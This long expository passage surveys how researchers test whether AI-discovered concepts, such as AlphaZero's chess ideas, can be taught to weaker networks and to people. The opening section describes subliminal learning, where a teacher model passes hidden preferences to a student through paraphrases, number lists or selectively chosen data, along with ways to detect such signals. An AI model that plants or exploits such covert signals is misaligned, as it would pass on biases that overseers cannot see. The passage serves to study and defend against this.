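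Restating the lesson can remove a hidden signal only if someone other than the teacher does it, and even that is not always enough. Gisler and colleagues had teachers paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes, and kept only the paraphrases that another model judged faithful. A dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases still raised its student's preference for dolphins by 19 points more than a neutral teacher's did. The effect was 18 points when every sentence said something unpleasant about dolphins. It varied between animals and was not statistically significant for owls. In *Phantom Transfer*, the teacher's preference survived even when a different model reworded every answer.

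For chess, replacing AlphaZero's probabilities with its chosen moves would remove much of the detail, but the number lists also contained only the teacher's choices and still carried a signal. It would be safer for an independent engine to label the positions, or for a person to write the rule down and make up new examples. Even then, the choice of positions can matter. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, a method that takes pairs of existing answers and keeps those in which a biased teacher's instruction most favours the better-rated answer. The teacher writes none of the answers, yet students trained on the selected pairs acquire the bias. Drawing the lesson's positions at random from a larger suitable pool would limit this, though the pool itself may be biased.

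Testing the student in a different format from its training is only a partial safeguard against hidden signals. In subliminal learning, the student trains on numbers, yet the teacher's preference appears when it is asked about animals. Amjith and colleagues changed the format further by using a student trained only on numbers to interpret the text prompts of an image generator. When the teacher preferred cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original model. Colours and artistic styles hardly changed, so a new format blocks some signals and lets others through. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that even using a different system prompt in testing than in training weakened or eliminated the effect.

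The examination can also include neighbouring concepts. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that in 75% of cases, the log-probability of some other trait rose more than that of the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. A student that improves as much on neighbouring concepts as on the one it was taught may have received a similarly imprecise signal, although a good lesson can also help with related ideas.

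Researchers can also search a lesson for a signal before any student sees it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looked for the instruction that would make a model most likely to write a given set of number lists. In 18 of 20 attempts, the instruction they recovered named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also worked on some lessons from which the student had learned no preference, so a lesson can contain a signal even when the student seems unaffected. The method needs a teacher that can put its own instructions into words, which a chess network cannot do.

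## Students with limited capacity and what their failures mean

An unrelated student gives some protection against hidden signals, but its limited capacity may make it fail even when the concept is real. Limited capacity here means that the student can't represent the concept, can't find it by training, or runs out of examples, memory or time. These failures don't show whether the concept is real, and each cause calls for a different change to the test.

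### Concepts a student cannot represent

Trimbach and Littman's method teaches exclusive-or in three rounds. The rule gives yes when exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1. A linear student multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers yes if the total, w₁a + w₂b + c, is positive. To learn exclusive-or, the student needs weights and a constant that meet four conditions at once.

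| a | b | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | c ≤ 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + c > 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + c > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0 |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, while adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both, so the student will fail however many examples it sees. If the lesson also supplies the product ab as a third input, the student can compute a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. With a constant of −½, it answers every case correctly. Michie's decision-tree program similarly needed to be given the differences between coordinates for its chess rule.

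A student that cannot represent a concept may still improve a little. The linear student can represent "a or b", which agrees with exclusive-or in three cases out of four, so its score could rise from 50% to 75%. But standard training on equal numbers of the four cases would not produce this rule. The trained student would assign a probability of 50% to every case, because any other weights give a larger average error.

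Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, offer a theory of how much of a lesson such a student receives. Teacher and student are both linear, with weights w\* and w₀ before the lesson, and the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. After unlimited training, its weights are

ŵ = w₀ + P(w\* − w₀),

where P keeps only some directions of the difference between the two. For a student that can adopt any weights, P keeps the directions that the lesson's examples cover. A low-capacity student can only reach weights in a smaller, feasible subspace, so P keeps only what the examples cover within that subspace.

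Suppose the teacher's weights are (3, 2, 1), the student starts at (0, 0, 0), and each example in the lesson involves either the first input or the second. An unrestricted student ends at (3, 2, 0), because no example involves the third input. A student that cannot change its second weight ends at (3, 0, 0). It misses the second weight because of its own restriction and the third because of the lesson, but a test score would not distinguish between these causes.

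The formula does not hold for every lesson. If the only example sets both of the first two inputs to 1, the teacher's total is 5. The restricted student can match that total only by raising its first weight to 5, and it will then overrate every case that involves the first input alone. A weak student can therefore learn a distorted version of a concept instead of part of it. This is another reason to test the student on cases where the concept almost applies.

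### Concepts a student cannot find

Other students could represent the concept but never learn it through training. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied sparse parity, a larger version of Trimbach and Littman's odd-or-even rule. Each example has 100 inputs, each +1 or −1. Its label depends on whether the product of six particular inputs is positive, and the student has to discover which six.

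In principle, 40 random examples are almost always enough to identify the right six. But, as in the smaller version, finding only some of them does not help a network predict the label. According to a known lower bound, networks of moderate width trained in the usual way need at least 100⁵, or 10 billion, examples, ignoring constant factors. Learning from a fully trained teacher does not avoid this, because the teacher's answers are the same as the correct labels.

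Panigrahi and colleagues used a teacher with 50,000 units in each layer and a student with 100. The teacher's accuracy barely changed for about 9.7 million training steps, then rose sharply until about step 10.8 million. During the rise, its outputs were correlated with each of the six relevant inputs separately. These correlations were a clue to which inputs mattered, but they faded with further training. One student learned from the teacher's checkpoint at step 10.2 million for a million steps, then from the finished teacher, and reached 100% accuracy. Students that started with a checkpoint from the beginning or end of the rise did not reach 100%.

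The successful student was no larger than the others, so the others could also have represented the rule. The best first teacher was also less accurate than the finished teacher. For a concept in AlphaZero, this suggests teaching with checkpoints from the period when the concept appeared. Schut and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint only as the student.

### Students that run out of time

In *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026), a student can learn from a lesson only if it already has the concepts the lesson depends on, and each round of teaching adds at most one concept. Suppose a student can count, but must learn addition before it can understand objects arranged in rows and columns, and must learn both before multiplication. The student needs at least three rounds to learn multiplication, whoever the teacher is, and three are always enough if the teacher knows the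 shortest route. Rephrasing the lesson on multiplication doesn't help until the student has the prerequisites.

This affects how researchers should divide a limited amount of teaching. If they spread six rounds equally over three such students, none learns multiplication, but if they give three rounds to each of two students, both do. Similarly, researchers who give thousands of candidate concepts the same short lesson will mostly find concepts for which the student lacked few prerequisites.

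The sudden jump from failure to success follows almost directly from Taşkesen's assumptions, and many networks improve more gradually. But the parity teacher improved nearly as suddenly. A researcher who had stopped its training after nine million steps would have seen little sign that it was about to learn the rule.

Dang and colleagues found a milder effect of time in language models. Two large models wrote solutions to 12,000 problems. For each problem, the researchers chose either the solution the student itself was most likely to have written (familiar) or the one it was least likely to have written (unfamiliar). They tested the students on ten sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. The table shows the average score after learning from unfamiliar solutions minus the average after learning from familiar ones. Sizes are in billions of weights (B).

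| Student | After one epoch (points) | After five epochs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −8.5 | −7.8 |
| 3B | −10.9 | −6.6 |
| 4B | −9.1 | −2.5 |
| 7B | −7.6 | +1.0 |
| 8B | −4.0 | +1.5 |

After one epoch, every student did better with familiar solutions. After five, the two largest did slightly better with unfamiliar ones, while the smallest had barely narrowed the gap. A test that stopped after one epoch would therefore have rejected the unfamiliar solutions, even though they eventually worked better for the larger students.

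These students differ in more than size. The 7B model specialises in mathematics, and the 4B and 8B models belong to a newer generation than the rest. Each score is the best from several checkpoints, four for one epoch of training and twenty for five epochs, which favours the longer training. This selection applies to both kinds of solution, so it matters less for the differences in the table.

### When a stronger teacher produces a worse student

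A superhuman teacher will usually be far more capable than its student, and several experiments suggest that this gap can itself cause failure. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten language models on worked solutions to competition problems from the 7,500-problem training set of MATH. They compared long, exploratory solutions with short ones, and solutions from a 72B teacher with those from a 3B teacher. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for some of the students.

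| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students learned more from short solutions than from long ones, and more from the small teacher than from the large one. The largest students showed the opposite pattern. These differences were much smaller for a 1.5B model with extra training in mathematics than for an ordinary model of the same size, so prior knowledge matters as well as size.

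These experiments compare lessons with each other, not with the student's score before any lesson. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) added that baseline and found that most of the lessons had made the students worse. Li and colleagues had therefore mostly measured which lesson did less damage. The cause is uncertain, but fewer weight updates went with less damage, so part of the problem may be that training disturbed skills the students already had.

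Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teaching could be expected to help, because the teachers' average score was more than 30 percentage points above the students'. Each teacher used every problem it solved, whereas Li and colleagues had kept only the problems that both teachers solved. Kajitsuka's team counted a result as a capacity gap when the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes and this advantage shrank or reversed as student size increased.

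The researchers found this pattern in eight of the 11 tasks where lessons from a 14B and a 72B teacher reliably helped, but in only two of ten when they compared short with long solutions. With teachers from a different model family, it appeared in one task out of five. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so a difference of a few points can be luck. When they repeated four of the tasks with three random seeds, no capacity gap was consistent across the seeds.

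The stronger teacher's advantage, where it had one, came mostly from supplying more examples. In a task about closing brackets correctly, the 72B teacher solved 90 training problems and the 14B teacher solved 49. Students of the two teachers differed by 18.5 points on average, but by only 3.25 when both lessons used the 44 problems that both teachers had solved. A teachability test should therefore use the same number of examples in each lesson. Otherwise, a concept may seem easier to learn only because its teacher gave more examples.

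Two further tasks show that a student's size alone is a poor predictor of failure. In multi-step arithmetic, the smallest student, at 0.5B, improved from 27% to 58% with the 14B teacher and to 89% with the 72B teacher. In counting objects, a 7B student scored 82% before any lesson and between 40% and 56% afterwards, depending on the teacher. The first score shows that this student had the capacity to count, but without that baseline, its low final score would have looked like an inability to learn.

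A reversal also occurs when students learn from full probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token of real text. Their formula for the student's loss has the form

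student's loss = teacher's loss + shortfall in imitation.

A better teacher has a lower loss but is harder to imitate. If three teachers have losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, and the student's loss is higher than theirs by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 respectively, then the student's losses are 2.70, 2.60 and 2.65, and the middle teacher is the best choice. Busbridge and colleagues found in their experiments that a better teacher can produce a worse student. The teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss, and they attribute the gap to differences in what the two networks can represent and how well they can be optimised.

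The way a student computes also matters. In *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) taught students with 0.4 billion weights using teachers with 0.8 to 3.9 billion. An ordinary student's loss, measured in bits per byte of text, fell from 0.896 without a teacher to 0.871 with mid-sized teachers, then rose to 0.873 with the largest. The researchers also tested a student that fed its final internal state for each token into its processing of the next one, which added 3.2% more weights. This student's loss fell from 0.860 with the smallest teacher to 0.851 with the largest, and never rose as the teachers got larger. The ordinary student's rise in loss was tiny, and the researchers do not claim that the difference between the designs is statistically significant. Still, the result suggests that the number of weights is only a rough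 measure of capacity.

### Intermediate teachers and staged lessons

If the gap between teacher and student is too wide, researchers can add networks of intermediate size, which learn from the large teacher and then teach the small student. *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019) introduced this method and found that adding steps, up to three, produced better students. Mistakes can build up along the chain, so *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (2020) has the student learn from all the intermediate networks instead of only the last. *MiCoTA* (2025) applies the idea to worked solutions, using an intermediate model to write solutions of intermediate length.

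Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, changed the order of the examples and the teachers together. Their students began with easy problems and a weaker teacher, then moved to hard problems and a stronger one. On primary-school word problems, a 0.5B student that scored 41.4% before the lesson ended with these scores, averaged over three runs:

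| Lesson | Score |
|---|---|
| Smaller teacher only | 44.9% |
| Larger teacher only | 44.6% |
| Smaller teacher, easy problems first | 45.7% |
| Smaller teacher then larger, problems in random order | 46.0% |
| Smaller teacher then larger, easy problems first | 48.5% |

When Cao and colleagues reversed the order of either the teachers or the problems, the gain over ordinary lessons nearly disappeared. The right combination of stages therefore mattered more than having stages.

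Their tests of general knowledge show how a misleadingly low baseline can exaggerate what a student learned. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, they used a different 0.5B student, a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. It scored 25.3% before the lesson and about 52% after an ordinary one, while guessing would give about 50%. The low starting score came largely from answers in the wrong format, so much of the apparent gain was probably from learning how to present an answer. In a teachability test, a short lesson on the answer format before measuring the baseline would prevent this kind of false pass.

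A concept can fail when taught in one step and pass when taught in several, as the parity rule did. A one-step failure is therefore weak evidence against a concept, and this applies to the failures among the 97.6% of AlphaZero's candidates that Schut and colleagues discarded. But a pass in stages also provides less evidence about the original lesson. In the parity experiment, the intermediate checkpoint gave the student clues about which inputs mattered that were harder to find in the labels or the finished teacher's answers. The result shows that the student can learn the rule with this help, but not that it could have worked it out from the teacher's final behaviour.

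The comparison lesson must have the same stages, or researchers will credit the concept with gains that come from better teaching in general. They should also test every intermediate student on the same held-out cases, because an intermediate network may replace the concept with a simpler rule that is easier to pass on, and the last student may then learn that rule perfectly. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) argues that a student can come closer to its teacher without doing the task better, so it helps to mark the answers against an independent standard.

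### A curve instead of a verdict

Testing a concept on one student gives one pass or failure, and how strong that evidence is depends on how often the student fails to learn real concepts. Suppose a candidate concept is as likely to be real as not, and the student fails to learn 95% of candidates that are not real. If the student also fails to learn 60% of real ones, a failure lowers the probability that the concept is real from 50% to 39%. If it fails to learn 10% of real ones, a failure lowers that probability to about 10%.

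Researchers can estimate this failure rate by teaching the student concepts already known to be real. In chess, they could teach labelled concepts such as knight outposts to students that have not yet learned them, in lessons of the same format and length. The estimate will probably be too low for superhuman concepts, which may be harder. But if a student cannot learn knight outposts from such a lesson, its failure to learn a new concept is very weak evidence that the concept is not real.

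A better design uses a graded set of students and reports how much each one gains from the concept, after subtracting the gain from the comparison lesson. The results might look like this for three hypothetical concepts, with gains in percentage points:

| Concept | Very weak student | Weak student | Moderate student | Student close to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 14 | 25 | 27 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
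| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A test with only the very weak student would reject all three concepts, while a test with only the strongest would pass A and B without distinguishing them. The curve shows that quite limited students can learn A but cannot learn B as it is taught here. Concept C may not be real, or it may need a longer or staged lesson, so researchers should try such lessons before rejecting it.

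Researchers can use further training runs to find out why a student failed. If its score is still rising when the lesson ends, it needs more examples or time. If the score has levelled off, a staged lesson or different starting weights may show that the student could represent the concept but had not learned it. If nothing works until the researchers add a new input or change the student's design, the original student most likely could not represent the concept, although only a proof like the one for exclusive-or can show that no weights would work.

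Students in a graded set should differ in origin as well as strength. Later checkpoints of the teacher are more capable than earlier ones, but their weights are also closer to the teacher's, so if all the students are checkpoints, better learning by the later ones could be due to either difference. Including an unrelated network at each level of strength would help separate the two.

No single student strength is ideal. A very weak student will fail to learn real concepts, so the test will wrongly reject them. Results from a student close to the teacher's strength are little guide to what overseers can learn, since overseers may be much weaker and work quite differently. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the 32B student scored 13.7 points higher with long solutions than with short ones, while the 1.5B student scored about seven points lower. Someone who tested only the 32B student would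 have wrongly recommended long solutions for the 1.5B student. When students of several strengths are tested, the most useful results come from those closest to the intended overseer. Even these are only a guide when the overseers are people, because human memory has limits that these networks do not share.

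## Human students

A network's success in learning a concept can show that the concept is teachable, but not that a person could learn it. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, the chess concepts that had passed both of their filters. Their study is the best-known attempt to teach people something an AI system discovered, though they call it preliminary.

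### Four grandmasters

The study had three phases. In the first, each grandmaster tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the grandmaster saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines. In the third, the grandmaster tried four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers offered no explanations and did not reveal which puzzles belonged together, so the players had to notice any common idea themselves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

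| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | |

The fourth player's gain is 6 percentage points if the second score is out of 16, but 9 if it is out of 15. Together the players improved from 25% to 47%.

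Some of this gain could be luck. If the lesson had no effect and each puzzle were an independent trial, a gain this large would occur about 2% of the time. But the puzzles are not independent, because they come in groups that share a player and a concept. If we count players instead of puzzles, all four improved, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if each player were equally likely to improve or decline. Much of the gain also came from one person. Without the first grandmaster, the players solved 13 of 40 puzzles before the lesson and 19 of 39 after, and a gain that large would occur by luck about one time in nine.

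Schut and colleagues analysed the results by concept and report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error does not fit their other figures. They tested 13 concepts, and players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Because each change is a whole number of puzzles, the smallest standard error consistent with these counts and the reported average is about 0.32. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero. That is still significant (p ≈ 0.02), but a less even spread of changes could raise p above 0.05.

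One of the eight successes was the concept in which White's bishop goes to g5 to provoke a weakening pawn move. In the first phase, the grandmaster who studied it immediately put the bishop on e3 and solved none of the four puzzles. After the lesson, the same player solved two of four new ones, but still called part of AlphaZero's plan in another puzzle "not natural". This improvement is weak evidence by itself. If a player can solve two of the eight puzzles with or without the lesson, a random split would put both in the second set of four 21% of the time.

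The failures are just as hard to interpret. On two concepts, a grandmaster solved fewer puzzles after the lesson than before, which might mean the player hadn't learned the idea or had learned to misapply it. But with only four puzzles, a player who had learned a concept would often show no gain. The table compares the results with the average expected if the lesson raised the success rate on every concept from 25% to 47%, and with the average expected if the rate stayed at 36% throughout.

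| | Improved | Level | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Same gain on every concept | 8.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| No gain on any concept | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

The results are almost exactly what an equal gain on all 13 concepts would produce, so the study gives no reason to think that people can learn some of these concepts and not others. However, one would also expect an equal gain if the players had learned something general that helped with every puzzle.

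### What the study could not separate

General learning is the main alternative explanation, and a larger sample would not rule it out. By the third phase, each player had seen a dozen or more puzzles in which AlphaZero often rejected the natural move. A player who had learned only to distrust the natural move would have done better on new puzzles of the same kind. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for surprising moves routinely. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster's score of zero out of 12 suggests that even a world champion may have had something to learn about this kind of puzzle.

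The network students had a comparison lesson to separate learning a concept from general learning, but the grandmasters did not. The researchers could have added one without finding more players by having each grandmaster study AlphaZero's solutions for half of the concepts and then take a test on all of them. A gain on the untaught concepts would have measured general learning.

A comparison between separate groups would need far more people. Suppose half of the 22-point gain was not specific to the concept taught, so that players would solve 36% of puzzles after a comparison lesson and 47% after the concept lesson. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 310 answers from each group, or 26 players per group with 12 puzzles each. That is 52 players in total, which is more than the number of world champions available to recruit.

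The study also used different puzzles before and after the lesson, since the players would have remembered the answers to the first set. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, but with four puzzles per concept, one set could easily be harder by chance. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, nobody can tell whether the first player gained most because of talent, easier concepts or easier puzzles.

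Scoring answers by whether they match AlphaZero's move is a bigger problem with world champions than with a weak network, because champions are more likely to find an equally good alternative. The players also wrote down their reasoning. Judges who did not know which phase an answer came from could have scored those notes for signs of the concept, which would have shown whether a player used it to find the right move.

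### Rules that people can run in their heads

According to Ai and colleagues, the first experiment to meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion appeared in 2018. It used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic programming. The concept was "grandparent", disguised as a relation in an invented chemistry so that the students would not recognise it.

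One group of 22 students studied labelled examples and tried to find the rule, but only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven, and 5.24 after seeing the machine's rule. Some of that improvement came from practice, because they had already worked on the problem once. A second group of 21 students saw the rule without first trying to find it, and averaged 4.33. The fairest comparison is between this score and the first group's average with only the examples, which was about 2.0 including the successful student. By that comparison, the rule added more than two correct answers.

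These students already knew the concept under another name, an advantage that a student of AlphaZero lacks. In an accompanying experiment with 78 students, those who could say what relation a rule described answered more questions correctly. Recognising the relation may have helped them understand the rule, or the reverse. Nobody can recognise a superhuman concept this way, although people may recognise some of its parts.

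A machine's rule can also do harm if it falls outside people's cognitive window, as happened in a simple two-player game. According to Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, this window depends on both a rule's length and the work needed to apply it. A short rule can take more work to apply than a long one. "Play a move after which you can win whatever the opponent does" is short, but if each side has eight moves available, checking it may mean looking at 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 lines of play. A list of eight features to look for on the board is longer, but a person can check each one at a glance.

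This limit has no close counterpart in the network experiments, because a network that has learned a rule applies it at the same speed every time. A person has to carry out the steps with a small working memory, and so may understand a rule but do worse by trying to follow it than by relying on habit.

The order of the lesson also matters to people. In the 2022 study, novices with no programming background learned merge sort, an efficient way of putting things in order. Some first learned to merge two rows of fruit already ordered by weight, by repeatedly comparing the first fruit in each row and taking the lighter one, and then learned to sort. Others learned the same skills in the opposite order. Sorting eight fruits by merging takes at most 17 comparisons (four to make ordered pairs, six to merge those into fours, and seven to finish), while comparing every fruit with every other takes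 28.

The novices who learned merging before sorting understood more, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Explanations of the machine's rules then helped people adapt their strategies and perform better. Ai and colleagues suggest that learning merging first helps by reducing the number of rules the learner has to consider for sorting. For example, if sorting takes six steps chosen from five basic actions, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible procedures. If merging counts as a single action, sorting might take three steps chosen from six actions, which leaves 6³ = 216 procedures. The number of examples needed to pick out the right rule grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it would fall by almost half.

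This finding in humans is similar to the result that staged lessons helped small networks. It suggests that the grandmasters might have learned more if their puzzles had been grouped by concept and ordered by difficulty.

### Explanations written by language models

In the 2018 experiment, the students read the machine's rules directly. Later successes relied on templates that experts designed by hand to turn the rules into words. Writing them is slow and requires someone who already understands the rule. In their 2025 trial, Ai and colleagues tried to automate this work with language models. The machine had learned to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to dividing the possible faults in half. Two models described the learned program in plain English, another combined their descriptions into an explanation, and three models rated the explanations.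 Human experts then chose among the highest-rated ones and rejected any with technical errors.

The researchers analysed the results of 144 people in three groups. Forty learned from practice problems with feedback, 62 also received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. All then answered 15 questions: five about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works in all three settings, so the pipe and list questions tested whether people could transfer it.

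Each answer earned marks for the information that the chosen test would provide, measured by its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of possible faults on the smaller side of the split. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit, a split of two and six provides 0.81, and a split of one and seven provides 0.54. Even the most uneven useful test therefore received more than half the maximum score, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

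The models' explanations made no significant difference in any of the three settings (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). With groups of this size, the trial would probably have detected a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

The researchers also analysed the 56 people who had done best on their first question. In this group, those given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those who learned alone, by about one standard deviation. The language models' explanations gave no such advantage. This finding needs to be replicated, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and they used only one question to identify strong starters. Still, it fits the idea of a cognitive window. The experts' explanations were brief and focused on the rule for choosing a test, while the models' were well organised but wordy.

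The judges' ratings did not predict what people learned. The judges were language models, and they rated explanations written by language models higher than the hand-made templates from two earlier studies, although those templates had succeeded in teaching people.

### Lessons for people who forget

People's limited memory affects which examples teach them best, as well as which rules they can follow. In 2014 Patil and colleagues compared training sets designed for an idealised learner, which could draw on every example it had seen, with sets designed for a learner that, like a person, recalled only a few examples when judging a new case. Human students did best with the second kind of set, which left out many of the ambiguous cases near the boundary between the two categories.

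That advice conflicts with teaching theory, in which cases on the boundary are often the most valuable. Suppose that in a row of 1,000 points, the first 400 are labeled yes and the rest no. The ideal teacher shows the student points 400 and 401. But if the student gives each new point the label of the nearest example they remember, point 300 is 100 steps from the yes and 101 from the no, so a slight memory error can reverse the answer. If the teacher shows points 200 and 601 instead, a student with perfect memory will draw the same boundary, halfway between them. But point 300 is now 100 steps from the yes and 301 from the no, so a student with a poor memory will still label it correctly.

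The prototypes in the chess study came from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. These positions may resemble boundary cases, which are useful to a network that can go through them 50 times but hard to learn from for a person who sees them once. The grandmasters might have learned more from clearer examples of the same concepts.

### Strategies that pass from person to person

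A student who does well on a test may have forgotten the lesson a week later, or may be unable to pass it on. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could pass on what they had learned, using 1,155 participants. Each made ten moves through a network of linked points, where each link added to or subtracted from their score. Most people avoid losses and settle for repeated gains of 200, for a total of at most 10 × 200 = 2,000. The best strategy is to take three early losses of 50 to reach links worth 400 each, for a total of up to 7 × 400 − 150 = 2,650.

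The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, a small neural network that had found the better strategy by practising on 1,000 networks filled three of the eight places in the first generation. All other players were human. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. They watched and copied that player's moves on four networks, then solved four new ones. The next generation learned from these solutions.

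In the populations without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered the better strategy. In the other 15 populations, machines took part only in the first generation. In each, at least one person in the second generation learned the strategy, and in nine it lasted until the end, after several rounds of players learning from other people. In each generation, about 30% to 50% of the human players in these 15 populations described the strategy in writing, but nobody passed those descriptions on.

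The design has most of what the grandmaster study lacked. The populations without machines served as a control, every network was new to the player, and the score measured success directly instead of agreement with the teacher. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that people can learn a strategy from a machine, though one far simpler than AlphaZero's. "Accept losses early" is a short rule, and people missed it because they dislike losses and had only a few minutes, not because it is complicated. Brinkmann and colleagues do not suggest that people could never have found it.

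The strategy also faded. In the generation that learned directly from the machines, people scored 405 points more than people in populations without them, but by the last generation the difference was only 229. Six of the 15 populations lost the strategy over three rounds of learning from people. At that rate, about 16% of the remaining populations would lose it in each generation, and about half would have lost it after four generations. Larger populations would probably keep it longer, because a strategy survives as long as a few people still use it well enough for others to copy.

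Finding a suitable task was difficult. In pilot experiments, people discovered the simpler strategies without a machine's help, but found strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves too hard to learn and pass on. Similarly, in computer simulations, strategies that were hard to transmit died out. These strategies did even worse when the simulated learners could not easily tell which of their predecessors had done best. Chess players can see who wins, but in fields where results are slow or unclear, people may abandon a good idea from a machine because they cannot see that it works.

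### Teaching by dialogue

The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why it had moved the bishop to g5. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models teach their concepts through conversation. The model would track what the user knows and finds confusing, offer examples, and set quizzes to locate gaps. It would aim for tasks that the learner can manage with help but not yet alone, which the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development. For example, a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring would get different puzzles from one with the opposite problem.

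At the end, the person would predict the concept's value on new cases. Kim and colleagues write the concept as a function f, which takes an input x and an output y and gives a value c. For a chess concept, c might represent whether the concept applies in a given position. The person's score depends on how often their guess matches f(x, y). If nobody can query f directly, researchers would have to look for improvement on the task itself, such as a higher chess rating.

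These two measures can give different results. A player might learn to recognise the positions where a concept applies without finding the right move in any of them, or find the moves without being able to say what the positions have in common. The grandmaster study tested only whether players found the right moves.

Kim and colleagues do not report an experiment. A dialogue would be harder to test than a fixed lesson because each student would have a different conversation. The control group would also need conversations that were as long and as well adapted to each student, but without the concept. Otherwise, a gain could come from having an attentive tutor. The teacher should not have access to the examination, because a model that writes quizzes and has access to the student's mistakes could coach the student for particular questions. Researchers would therefore have to choose the held-out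 cases separately.

A model that teaches through conversation may also explain its own concepts inaccurately. Kim and colleagues compare language models to native speakers, who form correct sentences but often cannot explain the grammar. The model might give a clear lesson on a rule that it does not follow. Asking students to predict the model's behaviour on new cases would expose this, because students who had learned the wrong rule would predict badly.

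### How well a machine student predicts a human one

Researchers use networks as students because networks are inexpensive, do not tire and are easy to copy. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that language models could stand in for people while researchers develop their teaching methods, with a final test on people. This substitution is useful only to the extent that models learn the same things as people from the same lessons, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do.

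The chess study with grandmasters comes closest to testing whether concepts that a network student can learn are also easier for people to learn. But all 13 of its concepts had already passed the test with a network student, so it had no rejected concepts for comparison. If people could learn 60% of the concepts that networks learn and 55% of those that networks fail to learn, the network test would be almost useless for choosing what to teach people, but the study's results would have been the same. Researchers would need to teach people some of the rejected concepts too, preferably without telling the players or the examiners which concepts had been rejected.

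They could also check whether the concepts that helped the network most were the ones that helped the grandmasters most. But with 13 concepts, the correlation would have to be about 0.55 or higher to be statistically significant, and scores based on four puzzles are so noisy that a correlation that high is unlikely even if the relationship is real.

Other experiments give mixed, indirect evidence. Milli and colleagues trained a teacher network on a fixed student network, and the teacher's examples also helped people modestly. Work by Patil and colleagues suggests that an artificial student is a better guide when it shares people's memory limits. However, the language models that rated explanations in the 2025 trial failed to predict what people would learn. Those models only judged the explanations, and a weaker model that had to learn the strategy from each one might have done better.

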